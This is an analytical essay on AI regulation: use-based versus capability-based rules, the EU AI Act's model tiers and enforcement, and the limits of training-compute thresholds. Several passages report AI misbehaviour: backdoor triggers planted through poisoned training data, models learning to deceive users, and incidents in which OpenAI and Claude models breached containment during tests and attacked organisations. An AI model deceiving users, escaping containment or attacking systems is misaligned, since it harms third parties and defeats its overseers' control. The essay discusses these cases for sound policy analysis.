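Businesses often prefer use-based rules because they expect them to be less burdensome. Dean Ball raised the opposite view, that use-based rules are more burdensome, in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, and examined it in more detail with Ketan Ramakrishnan in 2025. They count only five to ten American companies that develop frontier models, whereas a use-based rule can apply to every company that uses AI for a listed purpose. Their main example is the Texas bill HB 1709.

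Capriglione's bill, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", meaning one with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to things like jobs, housing and financial services, or on the cost or terms of those things. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the definition as including many of the smaller decisions that lead up to the final one.

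They give the example of a small business that advertises a job on social media. Because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, and employment is on the bill's list, the business would plausibly have to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for its use of social media. They think the same could even be true of an employer who uses a language model to help draft the job description.

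The example is weaker than it looks. The bill exempted small businesses, as defined by the US Small Business Administration, so the business in the example would have had no such duties. The bill also defined a substantial factor as one that was likely to alter the outcome and weighed more heavily than any other. A language model that improves the wording of a job description is very unlikely to outweigh every other factor in deciding who gets the job.

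The advertising algorithm is a harder case if the employer is large. People who never see the advertisement are less likely to apply, so legislators have good reason to care if the algorithm shows an engineering job mostly to men. The text left open whether the relevant decision was the hiring itself or each step towards it, so it is unclear whether the bill covered this. An employer might have needed a lawyer to find out, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's broader complaint.

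The bill would have required deployers to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial modification to the system. Each assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data, known limitations, cybersecurity and any risk of discrimination. Deployers would also have had to keep these records for three years after they last used the system. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that companies would have had to answer technical questions that even expert AI researchers might struggle with. The bill was less demanding than this suggests, since deployers would have had to include only what they knew or could reasonably find out, and developers would generally have had to give them the documentation they needed.

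A bank might have coped, especially since the bill let it reuse a similar assessment written for another law, but a retailer with no compliance department would have found it harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that companies would have left decisions about AI to senior managers, and that some would not have adopted it at all. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that general-purpose technologies spread best when many people can experiment with them.

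HB 1709 never became law in this form. According to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*, Capriglione rewrote it in March 2025 after criticism from business and free-market groups. The new bill, which Texas enacted in June, focuses on the government's use of AI. For private companies, it mainly bans systems built for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm.

Colorado also scaled back its AI law. The original Texas bill borrowed heavily from Colorado's 2024 law, which never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state replaced it the following month. The new version drops the broad governance duties in favour of notices, records and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). From January 2027, banks will have to tell customers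 when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). These duties take less work than an annual impact assessment and are probably more useful to somebody whose payslip an AI assistant misread.

Use-based rules can be heavier than rules on models, but legislators can make them fairly light. Either way, defining a decision remains difficult. Colorado's new law applies when a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision, and in August 2026 the state's attorney general was still asking for comments on whether to set a low or a high bar for material influence, according to 葉.

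### Deception that users cannot detect

Better drafting would not fix every gap in a use-based rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can generally do little to detect this. They also describe attacks in which someone plants malicious messages in the training data so that the model misbehaves only after a particular trigger. The bank could test its loan assistant on 10,000 old applications and find nothing wrong because none of them contained the trigger. A law could require the bank to run more tests, but the bank would still not know what to look for.

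Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a rule on how people use AI makes little sense if the danger is that the system will blackmail or defraud its users. The developer might miss the problem too, but unlike the user, it has the training records.

Use-based and capability-based rules therefore reach different harms:

| Harm | Use-based rule | Capability-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's simple or outdated software refuses borrowers unfairly | Yes, if the rule covers lending | No, because the software is below the threshold |
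| A criminal writes phishing emails with a model | Barely, because the criminal will ignore it | Partly, if the developer hosts the model and has to monitor misuse |
| A model learns to deceive its users during training | Rarely, because the deployer can't detect it | Yes, if the developer has to look for it and succeeds |
| A model attacks another company during the developer's own tests | Only if the rule covers such tests | Only if the duties begin before release |
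| Somebody misuses a dangerous model whose weights are public | Only afterwards, by punishing those it can identify | Only before publication, and only for developers within the law's reach |
| Many individually harmless products together damage society | Hardly | Hardly |

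## How the EU AI Act defines and regulates the most capable models

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models in two tiers. Developers of any such model must provide documentation and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also look for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. Both tiers are defined by what a model can do, but in practice developers determine which applies mainly by counting the arithmetic operations used in training.

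### The definition of a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The definition applies however the developer sells the model. It excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and lawyers disagree about how much this exception covers.

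This wording does not specify how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add an indicative test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit of training compute) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a small model by current standards.

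The European Commission's guidelines use training compute to identify general-purpose models because developers can estimate it fairly easily, and because the Commission thought it unfeasible to list the abilities such a model must have. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it, while a model below the compute threshold is general-purpose if it does many things well. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

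### Which models have "systemic risk"

The Act places a model in its higher tier, for models with systemic risk, if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, and the European Commission does not interpret it as a fixed level. A model could therefore meet it on release and fall short two years later without having changed.

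Under Article 51, the Commission is to specify tests and benchmarks for high-impact capabilities in later rules. A model is also presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can change this threshold, but until it does, the presumption will cover more and more models that are far behind the most advanced ones as training budgets grow.

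A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Because companies reserve computing capacity long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the training compute before pre-training, the long first phase that gives a model its general abilities, so the notification can arrive before the model exists. The developer's own later training counts towards the same total. A company that uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and plans another 3 × 10^24 to improve the model must notify the Commission, although neither phase would cross the threshold alone. It is harder to decide which operations belong in the total and to judge how well the total tracks capability.

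The developer can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the developer can support it with benchmark results, including forecasts if training isn't finished. The developer bears the burden of proof, and training compute far above the threshold counts against its case. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties stop applying, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

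The European Commission does not let a developer remove a model from the systemic-risk class by arguing that it has already made the model safe. A model that could help somebody build a weapon but refuses to do so stays in the class, and the refusals count as part of the developer's work to reduce the risk. This seems right, because safeguards can fail, and a developer whose model left the class because of its safeguards would no longer have any duty to keep checking them.

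The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that include the model's reach. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself. The duties then date back to when the model met the test, and the developer risks a fine.

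### Modifying somebody else's model

The European Commission normally treats a firm that modifies a model as the developer of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Suppose the bank with the loan assistant downloads a model whose training took 3 × 10^25 operations and trains it further on old loan files. The bank would become a developer only if this further training took more than 10^25 operations. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other model.

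No bank is likely to come close to meeting the criterion for modifications. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet it and describes it as primarily forward-looking. A firm that did meet it by modifying a higher-tier model would take on the higher tier's duties, because the modified model would also count as having high-impact capabilities.

The criterion measures how much work went into a change, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. The Stanford researchers who adapted LLaMA spent less than $600, and somebody who trains the safeguards out of a downloaded model may not need much more. The Commission justifies the criterion partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will affect the risk, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of small ones. If so, a company that publishes the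 weights of a highly capable model has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards, and assess the risk on that basis before publication.

### What developers have to do

Article 53 sets out the duties for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds more for models with systemic risk. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to have a representative there. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these requirements, unless they are classed as having systemic risk.

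| Duty | General-purpose model | The same with a free and open-source licence | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
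| Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | No | No | Yes |

Firms that build on a model should receive enough information to understand what it can do and where it fails, so that they can integrate it properly and meet their own duties. The bank's duties may include the Act's rules on high-risk systems if its assistant scores consumers' credit. If the bank thinks the developer has withheld information it owed the bank, it can complain to the AI Office, which opened a separate channel for such complaints when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

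The open-source exemption applies only if the licence lets anybody use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires extra permission once a product has more than a certain number of users. The European Commission reasons that published weights and technical details already provide much of the transparency that the documentation duties are meant to ensure. They reveal little about the training data, so the copyright duties still apply.

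The duties in Article 55 apply throughout a model's life, which the Commission counts from the start of the large pre-training run. A developer therefore can't meet them with a single assessment shortly before release. The Commission interprets serious incidents to include a cyberattack on the model and the model copying its own weights to somewhere outside the developer's control.

For the details, developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It names four risks that the developer of a model with systemic risk must always examine:

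- cyber offence, where a model carries out or assists attacks on computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as help with making a weapon;
- harmful manipulation, where a model is used to influence people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

The European Commission listed the same four risks when it announced the start of enforcement, adding threats to fundamental rights but not financial instability. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions a significant impact on the EU market, which may be broad enough to include financial instability. But a developer working through the four named risks would have little reason to ask what happens if many banks rely on its model at once.

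The Code is voluntary. If a developer signs it, the Commission focuses on checking whether the developer follows it, and may take this into account when setting a fine. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and can expect more questions from the Commission.

### The Commission's powers and staff

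Developers have had these duties since August 2025, although they have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model.

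The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fixed amount therefore matters only for developers with a turnover below €500 million. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) points out that a developer can be fined for refusing an information request alone. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) reports that the procedural rules the Commission adopted in July cover its access to models for evaluation, including through an API.

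In September, after the incidents at OpenAI, a Commission spokesman told journalists that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that a recall is the toughest measure in the Act and that the Commission had not previously raised it publicly in connection with specific incidents.

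The AI Office has more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to a reply to the European Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, which Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes. Not all of the 40 necessarily evaluate models. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the unit had no head and that the Office still lacked a lead scientific adviser. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has since become the adviser. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

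### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents developers and found the Office very cooperative before its powers took effect. Forkast reports that there were more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It says one set of questions covered safety and security, and another covered copyright and transparency.

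After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, both companies volunteered documents about the incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Scientific Panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

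On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

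An investigation would have to address whether the Act covers the two incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers these, because it exempts research. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

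Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before they reach the market. But the guidelines treat everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as a single model, and require the developer to assess risks throughout the model's lifecycle. If a research model shares its pre-training run with a model already on the market, the duties that apply to the marketed model arguably cover the research model too. If the research model comes from a separate run and the developer never puts it on the market, the exclusion seems to apply, however dangerous the model is.

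The European Commission treats internal use of a model as putting it on the market when the model is essential to providing a product or service to others, or when its use affects people's rights in the EU. This rule would probably cover a bank that trained its own general-purpose model to assess loan applications. It is less clear whether it covers a developer testing how well an unreleased model can attack software.

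### How much rests on developers' own word

The AI researcher Stuart Russell and several organisations, including Pour Demain and The Future Society, have objected in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify what developers claim about their training compute and evaluation results.

Classification depends heavily on what developers declare. A developer may estimate its compute by any method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A company that arrives at 9 × 10^24 operations doesn't have to notify anyone, although the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25 within that margin. An outsider could hardly check the estimate without the company's records of which chips it used and for how long.

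Still, this part of the criticism is less worrying, because companies that sell highly capable models usually want customers to know how capable they are. A model that matches the leaders on public tests will attract attention whatever its developer has declared. The Scientific Panel can then raise an alert, and the Commission can designate the model. This safeguard works much less well for a model that the developer keeps to itself, since nobody outside the company has seen what it can do.

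The criticism is stronger for compliance. The developer of a model with systemic risk generally designs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It may do all this honestly and still be wrong, so verification has to catch errors as well as lies. OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face without understanding what they meant, so a declaration from the company in June might have been sincere but badly mistaken.

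An information request does not solve this, because the answer is another statement by the developer, even if the threat of a fine makes it more careful. The Commission can go further and evaluate the model, either itself or through outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about how qualified and independent these evaluators need to be. The guidelines acknowledge that the field is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. Employees can also report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, which may be the best way to learn what a company has left out of its documents.

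Regulators often rely on declarations. Tax authorities also audit some returns, which makes people fill them in more carefully. The AI Office's safety unit has little more than one person for each developer that received the August requests, too few to audit them all. It could still closely examine the few developers with the most capable models, starting with their training records and pre-release tests.

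## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its higher tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Lawmakers chose training compute because it tended to rise with capability and was much easier to measure than capability itself, though both reasons have weakened since 2023.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

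Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the fullest early case for using training compute as a stand-in for capability. Their case begins with scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of many sizes. The more computation a developer uses in pre-training, the better the model predicts the next piece of text. Models that predict text better also tend to do better at other tasks. Heim and Koessler expect more capable models to be riskier because they have more abilities that people can misuse and because more people will rely on them.

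Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate the compute for a planned training run before there is a model to test. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. Because chips are expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A developer that used less compute just to stay below the threshold would normally end up with a worse model.

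Heim also co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The paper repeats most of these arguments but adds that compute helps to predict only a model's average performance across many tasks, and does so weakly once later training is taken into account. It is not a reliable guide to performance on any single task, which limits its use to a regulator worried about a specific risk such as cyberattacks.

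### Counting from the model's design

There are two ways to count. One starts from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. For every training token, the computer first runs the model forwards to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. So:

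training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta's technical report gives 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them at a time. Its design, called a mixture of experts, sends each token through a few parts of the model and leaves the rest idle. According to DeepSeek's technical report, 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

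6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Llama's training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold, and DeepSeek-V3's is a third of it. Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, rather than only those active for each token, would wrongly put its compute at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, above Llama's.

If compute were a good guide to capability, Llama should have been clearly the better model. DeepSeek's report compared the two on the same tests:

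| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.8% | 90.2% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 24.5% | 42.0% |

In this comparison, the model trained with less than a tenth of the other's compute was about as good at general knowledge and much better at mathematics and programming. The Act would have presumed high-impact capabilities only for the weaker model. The developer of one of the models ran the comparison, and a few tests can't cover everything a general-purpose model does.

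### Counting from the chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the developer achieves in practice. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

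Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, this cluster would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is plausible because large training runs usually last two to four months. But an outsider who knew the chips and the dates but had to guess the utilisation could misjudge the training compute by a factor of three.

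For 23 models with enough public information to use both methods, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This is more than the 30% margin the European Commission allows, although developers have better records than outsiders and may get closer results. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures, so that a large gap between them prompts questions. They prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about the model's design. However, it can't distinguish between training techniques, and it misses computation done on someone else's chips.

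Outsiders often lack the numbers for either method. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* uses figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates compute from the hardware or the model's design when the developer hasn't published it. Our World in Data noted in December 2026 that about half of the notable models have no figure at all, and many of these are the newest leading models.

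### Which operations belong in the total

In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the compute used for pre-training, because the scaling laws describe that stage. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model afterwards, usually added only about 1%. Other firms might also fine-tune the same model many times, and somebody would have to recalculate the total each time. Recital 111 of the AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that another model has produced.

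A year later, Erben and colleagues recommended counting, by default, all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model. They gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from that move took about 10^11, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, raises the same issue in language models, because the model has to produce the attempts before it can learn from them.

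The proposal leaves out computation used for failed experiments and for synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, although the recital explicitly mentions synthetic data. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, the proposal would include the computation used to produce those outputs but not the computation used to train the larger model. Nobody knows how to calculate what share of the larger model's training ends up in the smaller one.

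Ball and Ramakrishnan list further difficulties. If a developer restarts a failed training run from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count as training? If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, should a new model with that design also count as above it? Two American states could set the same threshold but answer these questions differently, so that a model was covered in one but not the other.

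Erben and colleagues reply that thresholds usually differ by a factor of ten, so smaller errors rarely matter. They would let developers skip detailed accounting for techniques that together make up less than 20% of total compute. This is sensible for a model at 4 × 10^25 operations, but not for one designed to finish just below the threshold.

### Better algorithms

Even an exact count of training compute becomes less informative about capability as developers learn to do more with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Using this scale, it estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about 15 months.

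Erben and colleagues assumed that training compute was growing faster than efficiency, though they warned that the measurements were very uncertain. If efficiency grew faster, they wrote, regulators might have to lower the threshold, which would also catch many older models that pose little risk. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Comparing that with Ho's estimate suggests that compute is no longer growing faster than efficiency.

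Neither rate is precise, and estimates of efficiency depend heavily on which models they include. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a figure ten times as high as Ho's. A commenter objected that this result was driven by Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

The same objection applies to the comparison between Llama and DeepSeek-V3. At a sixfold improvement per year, the five months between their releases would explain only about a factor of two, but Llama used more than 11 times as much compute. Much of the remaining difference is probably because Meta chose a design that uses every parameter for every token. The comparison therefore exaggerates how fast the field was improving, but it shows how far apart two developers can be at nearly the same time. That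 is a problem for any threshold that treats their training operations as equivalent.

xAI's Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

AI may now be making the problem worse by helping researchers find better methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed roughly 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's research to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, Globaia reports. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

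### Training after pre-training

Erben and colleagues also thought compute thresholds would become useless if developers kept the same pre-trained model and made it more capable through further training that added little to total compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for the training that followed, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. New reinforcement learning methods then made later training much more worthwhile. OpenAI focused on it, and GPT-5 used less training compute in total than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI considered this reversal temporary, and GPT-6 Astra now has the highest estimated training compute of any model, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations.

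The clearest early case was o1-mini, a much smaller version of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI introduced both in September 2024, and o1 used reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini outperformed many leading models in mathematics and programming, though it was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's failed SB 1047. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

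OpenAI has not published the compute for any of these models, so any estimate of how far they fell below the threshold is a guess. They were also less broadly capable than their scores in mathematics and programming suggest, since a small model usually stores fewer facts. But programming ability matters for cyberattacks, and a threshold meant to catch dangerous models should not require them to be good at everything.

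Developers can also train small models on the output of larger ones, a method called distillation. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used synthetic data to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model further. Its score on a standard test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68%, and the extra training took about 2% of the original compute. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on that test. Such gains are often limited to the subject of the training data, and small models still seem worse at reasoning across many fields. Distillation therefore works better for passing on one ability than for copying a whole frontier model.

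### More computation per answer

More inference compute can also make up for less training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference compute often helps as much as roughly three to ten times as much pre-training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb in powers of ten:

effective compute = power of ten for pre-training + 0.7 × power of ten for extra inference

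Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, runs with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 operations. Even at the bottom of the range Ord cites, it would perform like a model trained with 10^26.

Ord does not suggest that this works for every model or task. With many techniques, the improvement stops at some point however much compute the user adds. Extra inference helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The user also has to pay for it every time. A bank is unlikely to spend 10,000 times the normal amount on each loan application, but a hostile state might spend that much to find a single flaw in a power company's software.

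The effect also makes capability harder to measure directly. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that raising the compute limit in tests of AI agents changed how capable the agents appeared and how fast frontier capabilities seemed to advance.

The amount of compute a model uses at inference depends on the task. One customer may ask for a recipe, while another may have the model work on a piece of software for days. Ord points out that existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how somebody uses the object. This would make a capability-based rule partly use-based, and the developer could no longer tell before release whether its model was covered.

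As an alternative, Ord tentatively suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. This would have caught more small reasoning models in 2024. But by mid-2025 nearly all frontier developers had copied OpenAI's approach, so the lower threshold would now be the one that applies in most cases, and it would cover a great many models.

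### Loopholes and remedies

Developers can also use such techniques deliberately to stay below a threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and using more inference compute. For all of these except inference, the natural remedy is to count the earlier model's compute toward the new model's total.

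Adding up the training compute of a model's components can overstate its capability. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 operations, the sum is 10^26, but the result may be little better than its best component. Erben and colleagues would therefore normally count only the largest component in such cases. They concede that this rule could help developers hide compute, and say regulators may need to reconsider it if anyone exploits it.

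They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This might expose a false declaration, but an honest developer's model could perform just as well because of better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 would have been an obvious candidate for investigation. Investigators would need the training records, or an employee willing to talk, to tell whether the declaration was false.

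Closing loopholes would not restore the link between compute and capability. Developers adopt most of these techniques to save money or produce better models, and would do so even if no law mentioned compute.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The best evidence so far of how weak the link between training compute and capability has become came from Anthropic's chief science officer on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases considerably less. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on X that the figure includes training after pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

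According to Willison (2025), Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. They may well have been bigger, but nearly two years later most of the new ones were still below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold American legislators chose to identify frontier models.

"Most" allows exceptions, and Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Compute also still matters, despite the disclosure. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Those experiments don't count towards any particular model's compute, at least under the rules that Erben and colleagues propose.

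Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. This weakens the argument that outsiders can check the figure. A cloud company with records of the chips might still be able to check it, but a regulator that relied on public estimates would have put some models on the wrong side of the threshold. The LessWrong post raises a concern about international agreements that would depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, because dangerous models might soon need less compute than the monitors look for.

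### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler proposed using compute as an "initial filter" to decide which models regulators should look at and which developers must examine their models' risks. They never claimed that compute could show how dangerous a model is. Tests of the model would then determine which safeguards it needs, and most rules on AI would not depend on compute. They were partly answering the researcher Sara Hooker, who had warned in 2024 that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete.

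Erben and colleagues proposed using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it twice a year. They recommended raising the EU figure from 10^25 to 10^26 because they expected the lower figure to cover too many models for the authorities to assess. Their projections for August 2025 to August 2026 were extremely uncertain, ranging from 25 models to about 2,000.

This defence works well for models that the threshold catches unnecessarily. The AI Act allows a developer to show that its model is far behind the frontier, so the mistake leads only to some paperwork. The defence also makes most disputes about how to count compute less important, since an error of 20% matters little in a rough filter.

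Compute works less well as a first filter for models that fall below the threshold. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but nobody runs them on a model it misses. The threshold should therefore be low, but one designed to select only 10 to 20 models has to be high. Going by Kaplan's disclosure, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

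Tying the threshold to the largest known training run, another option that Erben and colleagues consider, would not have helped. A tenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10^25, almost the same figure. The EU's present threshold probably covers many more of the Claude models, although Anthropic has not published the exact numbers. For this purpose, the Commission was right not to raise it, even if that means a growing list of models that need little attention.

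Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold to catch those the threshold wrongly leaves out. That power could catch a model like DeepSeek-V3, but is unlikely to catch one that its developer keeps to itself. Relying on it also gives up the main advantage of compute, which is that regulators can act before a model exists, and requires someone to judge capability directly, which lawmakers had hoped to avoid by using compute.

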